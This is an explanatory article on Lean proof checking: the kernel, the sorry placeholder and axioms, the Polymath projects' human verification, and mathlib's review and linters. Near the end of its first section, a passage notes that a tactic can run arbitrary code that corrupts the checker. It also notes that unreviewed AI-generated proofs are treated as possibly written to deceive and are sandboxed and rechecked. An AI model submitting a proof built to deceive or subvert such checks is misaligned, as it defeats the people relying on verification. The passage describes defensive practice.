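# Machine-checked proofs as quality control in collaborative mathematics: Lean, mathlib and the Equational Theories Project

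## What does it mean for a computer to check a proof?

A proof assistant is software that checks whether every step of a proof obeys the rules of logic. People write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that the software can read. Examples include Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual. Lean's users have built a large shared library of mathematics called mathlib.

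A proof in a journal skips most of its steps. The author relies on the reader to fill them in, and a referee judges whether a competent reader could. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that it is more practical to use a computer. Translating a proof into a form that a computer can check used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 it became practical to leave much of this translation to AI systems, which is known as autoformalization.

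The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so a group of mathematicians can, in principle, accept proofs from strangers or unfamiliar programs. How far that principle holds depends on exactly what the computer checks.

### Statement and proof

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" loosely, sometimes for a statement and sometimes for the statement together with its proof. In Lean these are separate pieces of code, and Lean will compile a statement whether or not it is true. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. This statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A proof of it will never compile.

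Lean is based on type theory, a branch of logic. It treats a proposition as a type, in roughly the programmer's sense of the word, and a proof of the proposition as a value of that type. Just as the number 3 has the type "natural number", a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 has the type "2 + 2 = 4". Lean checks a proof by checking that the value has the type its author gave it, which is similar to what compilers for ordinary programming languages routinely do.

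### One theorem, from typed text to kernel

A very short theorem shows the whole route. It comes from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the language's introductory textbook, and its statement is this:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p
```

The claim is that if p and q are propositions, hp is a proof of p and hq is a proof of q, then "p and q and p" holds. The sign ∧ means "and", and Lean groups p ∧ q ∧ p as p ∧ (q ∧ p). The claim still needs a proof.

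An author could write the proof out directly. For anything much longer than this, it is easier to use tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build a proof. After each tactic, Lean shows the goals that remain to be proved.

| Command | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | p ∧ q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | splits an "and" into its two halves | p, and q ∧ p |
| `exact hp` | offers hp as the proof of p | q ∧ p |
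| `apply And.intro` | splits the remaining "and" | q, and p |
| `exact hq` | offers hq as the proof of q | p |
| `exact hp` | offers hp again | none |

These five commands are instructions for making a proof, not the proof itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes them. A parser turns the typed characters into a syntax tree. A program called the elaborator then runs the tactics as it translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is far smaller and more explicit than the one people type. The elaborator also supplies what the author left out. For instance, the rule `And.intro` applies to two particular propositions that the author never names, and the elaborator finds them by matching the rule against the current goal.

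What comes out is a proof term. Lean will print it on request, and a newer edition of the same textbook chapter, Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, shows the result:

```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

This is a function that takes two propositions, p and q, and a proof of each. It returns a pair whose first element is the proof of p and whose second element is another pair, containing the proof of q followed by the proof of p.

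The kernel, the small program on which correctness depends, runs only at this point. It works out the term's type from the inside out. Since hq proves q and hp proves p, the inner pair proves q ∧ p, so the outer pair proves p ∧ (q ∧ p). The kernel then compares this type with the theorem's statement. They match, so Lean adds the theorem to the results that later proofs may use. If the outer pair had begun with hq, the term would have proved q ∧ (q ∧ p), and the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel checks the proof of a research theorem in the same way, but the term is vastly longer.

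The textbook also gives a two-line version of the tactics, which produces exactly the same term. The kernel checks only the term, so a tactic can be arbitrarily complicated, and an accidental bug in it will at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. The search for a proof can be elaborate, but it must end in a term in a small core language, which a relatively small program can check.

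The kernel can stay small because the elaborator has already filled in the missing pieces. The elaborator has also rewritten recursive definitions in terms of simpler operations that always terminate, so the kernel doesn't need a separate test for termination. The official kernel is written in C++. Other people have written versions in Rust and in Lean itself, and the Lean project wants as many as possible so that people can check one against another. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes writing a kernel as "not an afternoon project" but well within an amateur's reach.

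### Gaps and axioms

Few people write a long proof from top to bottom, and Lean lets an author put the placeholder `sorry` wherever a proof ought to go. If `sorry` replaces the five commands above, the theorem still compiles, but with a warning. The placeholder is useful while work is under way, but a finished proof must not contain it, because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof of any statement, including a false one.

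Lean's `sorry` works by means of an axiom called `sorryAx`. An axiom in Lean is a statement that a user declares without proof, and Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean reference manual, demonstrates the danger in two lines of code. One declares as an axiom that falsehood is true, and the other uses that axiom to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, since anything follows from a falsehood. `sorryAx` can also be used to prove anything.

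Three axioms are a normal part of mathematics in Lean, and the manual describes them as consistent:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: given a proof that a type has at least one element, one may take an element of it. This yields the axiom of choice familiar from set theory, and Lean's proof that every proposition is either true or false also depends on it.
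- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two objects, they become equal once one passes to the quotient, the type in which linked objects count as the same. Mathlib defines a multiset, for example, as a list whose order does not matter, and this axiom makes two orderings of one list the same multiset.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those that enter through other theorems it cites. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that the editor shows a pair of blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. If `#print axioms` lists only the three standard axioms, the proof does not depend on a `sorry`. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, the proof relies on a calculation by compiled code, so a reader has to trust Lean's whole compiler and not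 just the kernel.

### Pull requests and continuous integration

Groups that write Lean together have adopted the working habits of software engineers. They keep their code in a shared repository, usually on GitHub, which most contributors have no right to alter. A contributor changes a copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the change into the shared version. Others can discuss it line by line, and a maintainer, someone with authority over the repository, has to approve it. Scripts build and test every version the contributor uploads, a practice programmers call continuous integration, or CI. The results appear on a tab next to the discussion (GitHub, *About pull requests*). Building a Lean project runs the kernel over its proofs, so a wrong step makes the build fail before anyone has spent time reviewing it. (A `sorry` raises only a warning, so a project that wants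 none has to test for it.) The Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration in algebra that began in 2024, worked this way. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that CI compiled each pull request and ran two further checking programs on it, and that each request was also reviewed.

### The library

Most Lean proofs start by importing mathlib. In Hales's example, a proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library instead of proving it again. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of what graduate students learn and some research topics.

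Mathlib began in the summer of 2017, when much of Lean's core library moved into a separate repository led by Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020) reports that it grew from 15,000 lines to 140,000 by the end of 2019, with 73 contributors and 11 maintainers. Two years later, the Lean community's *2021* retrospective counted 474,000 lines and 209 contributors. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.9 million lines. By October 2026, according to Hales, the library had 2.5 million lines, nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

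These figures somewhat overstate mathlib's growth, because the counts for 2019 and 2021 leave out blank lines and comments, while the 2025 count seems to include them. A tally that a user posted in November 2025, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), shows 1.93 million lines, of which only 1.25 million were code. Counting only code, mathlib grew about ninefold between 2019 and 2025, rather than nearly fourteenfold.

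Mathlib is smaller than some other libraries of machine-checked proofs. Baanen and colleagues give 4.8 million lines for the main Isabelle archive and 3.7 million for Mizar's. Mathlib's contributors set out to build a single library whose parts fit together, and every addition has to pass human review as well as the kernel's check.

### The claim and its assumptions

People who recommend machine-checked proofs usually claim that a checked proof requires no trust in its author. Bolan and colleagues say their project needed this because of its size. In a traditional collaboration, fewer than ten mathematicians, who may well know one another, go over each other's drafts until they are reasonably sure of them. The Equational Theories Project had over fifty contributors from several time zones and very different backgrounds. They did not know each other well enough to trust each other's work,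 and they produced too much of it to read.

A far more extreme case came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, nearly seven times the length of mathlib. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. This did not require anyone to read the whole library. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the library's theorem is exactly mathlib's statement, and Lean's kernel and several other programs then checked the exported proof. An explanation of the proof's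 new ideas had not yet appeared.

So the claim can hold at a very large scale, regardless of the author's reputation. But each of those steps was included to cover an assumption.

Trusting Lean's verdict on a proof requires, among other things, a sound kernel. Lean's logic must be free of contradiction, and the program that implements it must have no fault that lets a false statement through. There is good reason to trust the logic. Hales points to 1997 work by B. Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of Lean's family, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional infinite cardinals. The program can have bugs, as any software can, and Lean's kernel has had at least one that made it unsound.

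Lean's kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, so a person has to judge whether that statement expresses the theorem in the paper. For example, a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Finally, the surrounding software has to be trustworthy. The elaborator, the imported libraries and the computer they run on all stand between the author's file and the kernel. A tactic can run any code, so just building a malicious file can corrupt the tools meant to check it. The Lean Language Reference considers the blue check marks enough for everyday work among people acting in good faith. For a proof that may have been written to deceive, it recommends building in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and rechecking the exported proof outside it. It includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

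## How did the Polymath projects check their results?

Mathematicians tried open collaboration on research problems well before they could practically check the results by computer. On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether many people could solve a hard problem together in public, mostly through short comments. The first attempt became Polymath1, and other mathematicians soon started projects in the same format. Participants wrote ordinary mathematical prose, so someone had to read each argument to check it.

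### From comment to paper

Gowers thought a large group might have two advantages over a mathematician working alone. Someone in the group is more likely to have the lucky idea that solves the problem. The members also know different things, so one of them may see at once that a proposed lemma is false, while a person working alone could take weeks to discover this.

Michael Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* reproduces most of Gowers's proposal, including its twelve ground rules. Gowers wanted comments to be short and easy to follow. He welcomed half-formed ideas, even ones that were probably wrong, and asked participants to point out flaws politely. A participant who expected to settle a question with two weeks of private work was supposed to explain why it looked feasible and let the group try first. Participants were to write full technical proofs only when others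 wanted them. Ideally, each proof would yield "a short statement that others can use without understanding its proof". Lean's users treat mathlib theorems in much the same way, but a Polymath participant who did this was trusting whoever had read the proof.

The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* describe the more settled structure of later projects. Participants posted contributions as comments on a research thread, where others criticised them or built on them. Finished arguments went onto a wiki, along with the project's notation, bibliography and list of open problems. A separate discussion thread gave casual followers summaries and a place to ask questions. If the project produced something publishable, participants wrote the paper together and submitted it under a pseudonym, usually D.H.J. Polymath. Journal referees then read it like any other paper.

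Nobody was formally responsible for deciding whether an argument was correct. Moderators repaired formatting and opened or closed threads, and any registered user could edit the wiki. In effect, an argument was settled when the people following it stopped finding fault with it. The blog also tried letting readers rate comments "Useful" or "Needs Work", partly to flag errors. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who helped run several of the projects, noticed that people were also using the ratings to show which comments they liked. Another reader objected that six votes meant little if 150 people had read the comment.

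### Polymath1

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem for the first project. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved it, but using difficult methods from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems. Gowers wanted a purely combinatorial proof.

The theorem concerns strings of length n made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. A template such as 1x3x produces three strings when every x becomes 1, then 2, then 3: 1131, 1232 and 1333. Three such strings form a combinatorial line. For any fixed fraction, however small, if n is large enough, every set containing at least that fraction of all the strings must contain a line. The same holds for an alphabet of any size. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* compares the setting to tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. On a board with enough dimensions, nobody can fill even 1% of the squares without completing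 a line.

Gowers had originally aimed only at an important special case, using an approach he had suggested. About six weeks later he announced that the problem was "probably solved". The group appeared to have a proof of the full theorem by a different approach, but he said "probably" because the proof was still a convincing outline. Writing it up took closer to six months, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014). The *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper in 2012.

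In *The Polymath project*, Nielsen (2009) counted over 1,000 mathematical comments in the first seven weeks and about 59 wiki pages. The project's timeline listed notable contributions from 23 people, though he warned that this was a rough measure. That was a large number for a mathematics paper, but Gowers wrote that he had expected dozens of contributors and that the number had instead settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Polymath1 therefore showed that mathematicians could find a proof in public, but it was a weak test of whether they could accept one from strangers.

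### Polymath8

A better test came in 2013, after Yitang Zhang proved in May that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by no more than 70,000,000. Nobody had proved any finite bound without assuming an unproved conjecture. The twin prime conjecture says that the bound can come down to 2. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest bound his method would give, and within weeks people were posting improvements on blogs. Tao (2013), in *Polymath proposal*, suggested turning this effort into an official project to lower the bound and to understand Zhang's paper. By then the bound had already fallen to 4,802,222.

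Zhang's method uses admissible sets. A set of whole numbers is admissible if, for every prime p, its members do not leave every possible remainder on division by p. For example, {0, 2, 6} is admissible, but {0, 2, 4} is not, because its members leave all three possible remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Zhang proved an estimate of how evenly the primes are distributed among certain arithmetic progressions. He used this to find a number k (3,500,000 in his paper) such that any admissible set of k numbers can be shifted in infinitely many ways to contain at least two primes. The difference between the largest and smallest members of such a set is then a bound on the gap.

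The work was therefore divided, by mid-June, among five groups. Three worked on the distribution estimate, one turned each new estimate into a smaller k, and one searched for narrower admissible sets. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. The groups produced improvements daily for several weeks.

Some parts were easier to check than others. A short program can test whether a set is admissible, and Zhi-Wei Sun of Nanjing University posted one with his results. But checking a distribution estimate required working through pages of difficult analysis. On 7 June Sun announced a bound of 116,386, "provided that" Tao's new value of k, 11,018, was correct. Neither number held up, and five days later the project's best k was 22,949 and its best bound was 249,180. Sun's program could check his set but not the value of k that his bound depended on. He had stated that dependence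 in words, whereas Lean's `#print axioms` command would find an unproved assumption automatically.

Participants kept track of such doubts on Polymath8's *Bounded gaps between primes*, the project's main wiki page. It lists the records in a table, where a question mark means that a value is unconfirmed or conditional, two question marks indicate the theoretical limit of a method, and a line through a value means that it relied on a computation since retracted. Bold type is for the best bound in which participants had high confidence. Some of the entries show how the checking went:

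| Date in 2013 | Entry | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | k = 34,429 | The calculation had neglected an error term. Participants later confirmed that the error was small enough. |
| 10 June | k = 23,283 | The next day someone found a problem in the computation of k. An argument posted on 12 June avoided it and gave 22,949. |
| 18 June | k = 5,454, then 5,453 | Typos in an estimate put both values in doubt the next day, but other refinements made up for them. |
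| 5 July | an improved distribution estimate | Participants confirmed the computations on 20 July. |

The largest retraction, on 7 June, began with a preprint from outside the project, in which János Pintz, an expert in the field, improved Zhang's constants. Participants quickly built on it, then found two problems. One formula had the exponent 3a/2 instead of −5a/2, which affected the numbers in the rest of the paper. Another step relied on an estimate from an earlier paper, co-written by Pintz, that did not appear to be justified. Participants withdrew many of the day's results and had confirmed corrected values by 8 June. Pintz fixed both problems in later versions. The wiki also lists ten corrections, mostly of misprints, to Zhang's own paper, which the *Annals* had already refereed.

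Polymath8 accepted work from at least one pseudonymous contributor, v08ltu. On 4 June v08ltu posted a detailed analysis of where Zhang's argument lost efficiency, suggesting that a key parameter, which Zhang had set at 1/1168, might rise to 1/240. Tao thanked them but warned that the others might take a while to catch up and confirm the calculations. The wiki recorded 1/240 with two question marks. The estimate that participants confirmed four days later allowed nothing above 1/828, although the project passed 1/240 later that month. v08ltu's name appears beside many of the confirmed values. So a pseudonymous stranger could contribute at the highest level, as long as somebody with enough expertise had time to redo the work.

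### Checking the paper

By the end of July participants had reduced k to 632 and the bound to 4,680. They wrote the paper in a shared folder, working on different sections in parallel. It came to 163 pages, three times the length of Zhang's. Tao saw the division of labour as an advantage because nobody had needed to absorb the whole argument during the research. Somebody still had to absorb it before publication, and by 21 October participants had proofread all the sections behind the main results at least twice.

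One of these readers was Emmanuel Kowalski of ETH Zurich. He had planned a quick review but ended up checking the whole text line by line and recalculating every numerical constant without copying and pasting. He found one rather minor mathematical mistake, and no numerical value had to change. The journal's referees, whose reports he called extremely thorough, then found a few more similar mistakes.

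That is a good result for 163 pages of hard analysis, but Kowalski was wary of generalising from it. He wrote that a paper of similar length "without a strong guiding hand like Tao's" could have serious problems if its authors worked separately and did not fully master every part. Wouter Castryck, who had worked on the project's search for admissible sets, admitted that he had not grasped every detail of the paper and found this somewhat uncomfortable for a "coauthor".

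### Who did the work?

In *The Polymath Project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) traced the history of Polymath1 using data analysis and visualisation. They found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but almost all users contributed something highly influential. Leadership was also important to the project's success.

In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues collected comments from the later projects as well, with their authors and times. They compared these with comments from the mini-polymaths, in which people tackled International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the same format. Both involved hard mathematics and many of the same people, so the main difference was that an Olympiad problem certainly has a solution within reach. Activity was substantially more concentrated in the research projects. The researchers also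 tested whether an algorithm could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The algorithm did better than chance, and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. But this task was harder than telling the two kinds of project apart, and a newcomer could not easily tell which of several hundred comments mattered.

In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, Martin and Pease (2013) classified the 174 comments in the third mini-polymath and found that only 24% helped to develop the final proof. Examples accounted for 33%, and the others included conjectures and remarks that kept the conversation friendly. This was one discussion of one Olympiad problem, so the percentages may not carry over to research. But they suggest that a system that accepted only finished proofs would need a separate place for discussion.

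### What participants gained and what it cost them

Participants in Polymath8 learned a lot from reading one another's work. Polymath's retrospective includes ten first-hand accounts, one of them from Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate in Memphis who followed the project through a weekly seminar. David Roberts, a category theorist, had found Zhang's preprint baffling and understood its ideas much better after reading Tao's posts. Gergely Harcos joined to learn the subject and, because he preferred to check every line, became what he called an "early referee". He also posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. They are all still on the blog, and he said he did not regret posting them.

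Public discussion also brought out knowledge that might have stayed private. Soon after participants worked out the best form of one function in the argument, someone pointed out that the solution was already in the literature. Thomas Engelsma shared a database of admissible sets that he had computed over a decade earlier. Philippe Michel and three colleagues had a better version of one of Zhang's estimates, and Michel thought they would never have published such a technical improvement without the project. Pace Nielsen realised that a construction the group was attempting would contradict a known limit on the method.

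Public reading could also expose errors in a proof written by someone outside the group. In 2010, a group that was not officially a Polymath project but used Polymath's format and wiki examined Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP, one of the best-known open problems in computer science. The group reached a strong consensus that the errors were unlikely to be fixable.

The accounts of Polymath8 come mostly from people who enjoyed a successful project, so they probably understate the drawbacks. Even so, several participants mention that making mistakes on a permanent public record was uncomfortable. Colleagues told Pace Nielsen they were impressed by his bravery. Three of the ten contributors wrote that they were surprised by how much time they had spent on the project. Tao, who had put aside a long research project, called the experience exhausting as well as rewarding.

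Assigning credit was also difficult. Gowers had expected the public record to solve this, since anybody could look up who had said what, but a hiring committee could not tell from the record how much a comment was worth. James Maynard and Pace Nielsen, neither of whom had a permanent post, took part knowing that it might count for little. Scott Morrison objected that the wiki credited him with improvements when he had only typed in Tao's formulas and run a search. Years later, after two people had published a paper that drew on an online discussion without sharing the credit, an academic asked on the polymath blog whether to let a PhD student join a project. Tao replied that the timestamps could at least establish who had an idea first, and that experts who followed a project tended to recognise its contributors informally.

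### Why Polymath stayed small

Gowers had hoped that many people could each make a small contribution, but he concluded that even a small contribution to Polymath1 required an understanding of the big picture. Nielsen, in *On scaling up the Polymath project*, added that following a conversation takes more effort as more people join, until participants spend their time keeping up instead of working on the problem. He guessed that Polymath1 was near that limit, and already past it for some people who would have liked to join. Polymath8 peaked at about fifty comments a day and had perhaps one or two dozen active participants.

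Nielsen looked to open-source software for a remedy. A new programmer can read the current code without reading the discussions that produced it, and a list of known bugs offers small, self-contained tasks. Polymath's wiki reduced how much discussion newcomers had to read, but they still had to follow much of it.

The format also suited some problems better than others. By the time of Kloumann and colleagues' study, there had been nine Polymath projects, with mixed results. Polymath4, on fast methods of finding primes, produced a modest partial result, and several others stalled once their initial ideas ran into obstacles and participants gradually left. Tao said in *Strength in numbers* (2014) that Polymath "hasn't turned out to be a game-changer", though he thought it a valid alternative that worked in some cases. Projects did better when the problem interested many mathematicians and split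 into independent parts, many of them solvable with known techniques. Projects that seemed to need a new idea had not done very well.

Polymath8 partly supports his view. While its participants were proofreading their paper, Maynard, who had stayed out of the project to avoid competing with it, announced a simpler method that soon brought the bound down to 600. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. Maynard then joined a second phase, which lowered the bound to 246. Its participants found a useful new trick, but only after several weeks of near misses, and the trick modified a method that Maynard had already supplied.

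Aniket Kittur, a researcher who had studied Polymath1, later called it "a bit of a perfect storm" in Inverse's *Dream Teams*, because it came along when people were experimenting with new ways of working together online. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes one of its successors, which aims to combine human intuition with "machine-assisted rigor". The successor's team includes Jason Dyer, who took part in Polymath1 while teaching high-school mathematics.

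Tao and Pace Nielsen went on to work on the Equational Theories Project. Bolan and colleagues explain that it did not use the Polymath model because human moderators could not have reviewed over twenty million mathematical statements. Contributing was more demanding than in a Polymath project, because formal contributions had to be in Lean. In 2013 Tao had hesitated even to adopt annotation software for Polymath8's reading seminar, worrying that anything more complicated than a comment box would put people off.

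## If the computer checks the proofs, what do mathlib's maintainers review?

Polymath8 could rely on an argument only after someone with enough expertise had checked it. In mathlib, Lean's kernel checks the proofs. People still review every change before it enters the library, and they cannot keep up with the submissions. They decide whether the new code would improve the library, and seldom need to look for gaps in a proof.

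The maintainers take review seriously because they have to maintain what they accept. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib's values*, they agree to do so indefinitely. Lean and mathlib change all the time, and somebody has to repair the old code that breaks. The maintainers' slogan for this is "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point".

Anyone who only wants a theorem checked can skip the review. Many large projects, such as the one formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, keep their proofs in a separate repository that imports mathlib. But the Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* explains that each project updates to new versions of mathlib on its own schedule, so a third project often can't import two of them at once. Code inside mathlib always works with the rest of mathlib.

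### The route of a pull request

In 2025 the GitHub user Bergschaf opened pull request #25089, which defined sublocales. A locale is a kind of topological space described by its open sets instead of its points, and a sublocale corresponds to a subspace. The pull request added 265 lines and changed six files. Bergschaf wrote in the description that several definitions were possible and that this one came from nLab, an online wiki.

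The pull request built on an earlier one, #24941. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* advises splitting work into small, self-contained pieces like this. Bots keep a dependent pull request off the review queue until the maintainers have dealt with the one it depends on.

When a contributor opens a pull request, the continuous integration (CI) system builds mathlib with the change, runs the linters and checks for extra axioms. One script labels the pull request by subject, such as `t-order` for order theory. Another posts a comment listing renamed lemmas and import changes, and updates it with each new version. If the build succeeds and nothing else is holding the pull request up, it appears on the review queue, a public web page.

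Anybody may review a pull request. In 2025 mathlib began assigning reviewers automatically as an experiment. A program looks for people who know the subject and have time, then picks one at random. Others are welcome to take over the review. A reviewer who wants changes adds the label `awaiting-author`, which takes the pull request off the queue, and the author removes the label after dealing with the comments. Two people besides the author discussed pull request #25089, including Yaël Dillies, a member of mathlib's reviewer team. The discussion ran to 71 comments, including messages from bots.

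When a member of the reviewer team is satisfied with a pull request, they write `maintainer merge`, which notifies the maintainers. Pull request #25089 had reached this stage by 1 July 2025, when the Lean community's *Maintainers page* listed it as stale. It had been in review for 37 days, with no change in status for the last 23.

Only a maintainer can give final approval. If just a few small corrections are left, the maintainer can delegate the merge to the author, who makes them first. A bot called bors then builds the change again and merges it only if it passes every test. This second build is necessary because two pull requests can each pass alone but fail together, for instance when one renames a lemma that the other uses.

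Trivial changes tend to get reviewed sooner because reviewers often start with pull requests labelled `easy`, which typically add one lemma or correct a typo. A pull request generally doesn't qualify for the label if it changes more than 25 lines, adds a definition or alters the statement of an existing theorem.

### What reviewers look for

Work on a mathlib pull request often seems to continue after the code first compiles. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 11,409 accepted versions of pull requests. For 3,687 of them, nearly a third, they also found an earlier version that had built successfully and that the author had then revised. Some authors will have made these revisions without being asked, so the figure doesn't measure reviewers' influence exactly.

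The Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists questions for reviewers, roughly from easiest to hardest. They concern style, documentation, location, possible improvements and how well the code fits the rest of the library. A new reviewer can comment usefully on the first two or three, but judging the fit generally takes several months of experience.

Maintainers pay the most attention to definitions. Lean can check that a definition is valid, but not that it defines what the author intended. A correct definition can also be awkward to use. Textbooks on type theory often define a vector, meaning a list of fixed length, as a new kind of object with its length built in. Mathlib instead uses an ordinary list together with a proof that the list has the right length. Both definitions describe the same thing, but with mathlib's version, most operations on vectors can reuse the list operations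 already in the library.

Reviewers also ask for lemmas that show how a new definition behaves. These lemmas make the definition easier to use and provide evidence that it means what it should. For example, pull request #25089 included a proof that sublocales correspond exactly to nuclei, another concept in mathlib, with the order reversed.

Reviewers also want a theorem to be general, assuming as little as possible and concluding as much as possible, so that people can use it in situations its author never considered. A calculus textbook may use definitions that only make sense for the real and complex numbers, but mathlib's calculus also covers the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use. Its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions. General definitions are also less likely to need later changes that would break other people's projects.

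Generality makes the library harder to search. The review guide mentions newcomers who ask whether mathlib is really missing vector spaces and group homomorphisms. It has both, under the names of the more general concepts `Module` and `MonoidHom`. Even experienced contributors sometimes submit a result that is already there, so reviewers look out for duplicates.

Strict naming rules help people find what they need in mathlib. A newcomer might call a lemma `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1`. Its mathlib name, `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`, is hardly more readable to an outsider, but someone who knows the rules might guess it.

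Reviewers also check that each theorem is in the right file. In #5742 the author was working on norms for an algebraic construction called the unitization, and put a basic fact about it in the new file. The fact didn't involve norms, so it belonged in an earlier algebra file, where people could use it without importing any analysis. A contributor can also make the opposite mistake, putting a theorem in a file that seems suitable and then adding a large import to make the proof work. This happened in #16964, where the reviewers were concentrating on other things and missed it. #18194 later fixed the mistake.

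Finally, a reviewer may suggest a better proof, even though the kernel has accepted the submitted one. In #5602 the reviewer asked whether the proof could make good use of an existing lemma, `Algebra.adjoin_le`. Using it cut the proof from ten lines to three. The guide warns against shortening a proof so far that nobody can read it, but a short proof built from library lemmas leaves less to repair when something changes.

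### How a true theorem can be a bad addition

Mathlib's automation uses the library's own theorems, so a new theorem can change how existing tactics behave. The clearest case is `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions. If an author tags an equation with `@[simp]`, the tactic will replace the left-hand side with the right-hand side wherever it can. Here are two such equations about integers, without their proofs:

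```
@[simp] theorem sub_to_add (x y : ℤ) : x - y = x + -y
@[simp] theorem add_to_sub (x y : ℤ) : x + -y = x - y
```

Both theorems are true, and the kernel would accept a proof of either. But with both tags in place, `simp` would turn x − y into x + (−y), turn that back into x − y, and repeat these steps until Lean stopped with an error. Any proof that called `simp` on a subtraction could fail, including proofs by people who didn't know about these two theorems.

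Other additions are merely useless. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) gives the example of a lemma stating that f(0 + x) = g(x). Since `simp` works from the inside out, it first simplifies 0 + x to x. The resulting expression, f(x), doesn't match the lemma, so `simp` never uses it. The lemma's author may not notice, because the lemma causes no error.

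Type classes can cause similar trouble. Lean uses them to infer, for example, that the integers form a ring. Suppose some theorems need a type to have a default element. One contributor adds a rule that any type with a 0 can use 0 as its default, and another adds a rule that any type with a 1 can use 1. Each rule is reasonable, but the integers have both, so Lean may pick 0 in one place and 1 in another, and two expressions that look identical on the screen will be different. Lean's users call this a diamond because two routes lead to the same place. Reviewers check new rules for diamonds, which can be difficult to spot.

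Even a harmless rule can slow Lean down. Lean tries every possible route through these rules before a search fails, so one careless addition can delay files that don't use it. Baanen and colleagues report that Yuyang Zhao's reorganisation of the rules for ordered algebra made the searches 20% faster and compilation of the whole library 6% faster. A server now times every change to the main version of mathlib, and a bot reports any measurement that changes by 5% or more. Reviewers can also request timings before a merge by writing `!bench` on the pull request.

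### What linters take over

Few reviewers could check all of this by eye, so mathlib's developers have turned some of the rules into linters. In 2025 mathlib had 26 syntax linters of its own, 10 more from packages it depends on, and 17 environment linters. A syntax linter examines each command as the author writes it and can warn them immediately. An environment linter runs later, on the finished definitions and theorems, and can compare them with the rest of the library.

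An environment linter called `simp_nf` catches lemmas like f(0 + x) = g(x). For each lemma with the `simp` tag, it tests whether `simp` would rewrite the left-hand side. If so, the lemma may never apply. The linter's first version found more than a hundred such lemmas in mathlib. In some cases, the equation that made the lemma useless was in a later file, so a reviewer who read only the lemma's own file would have had no reason to object.

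The `flexible` linter, a syntax linter, looks for proofs that work today but are likely to break. It divides tactics into two kinds. Flexible tactics, such as `simp`, accept many different goals and do as much as they can. Rigid tactics, such as `rw`, make one specific replacement and fail if the expression to be replaced isn't there. For example, a proof might use `simp` to reach a goal containing 2 * n, then use `rw` to replace 2 * n. If someone later adds a `simp` lemma that simplifies 2 * n, `rw` will have nothing to replace, the build will fail, and the person who added the lemma will have to repair someone else's proof.

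To prevent this, the linter follows every hypothesis and goal through the proof and warns if a rigid tactic acts on something that a flexible tactic has changed. It exempts flexible tactics with predictable results, such as `ring`, which rearranges algebraic expressions into a standard form.

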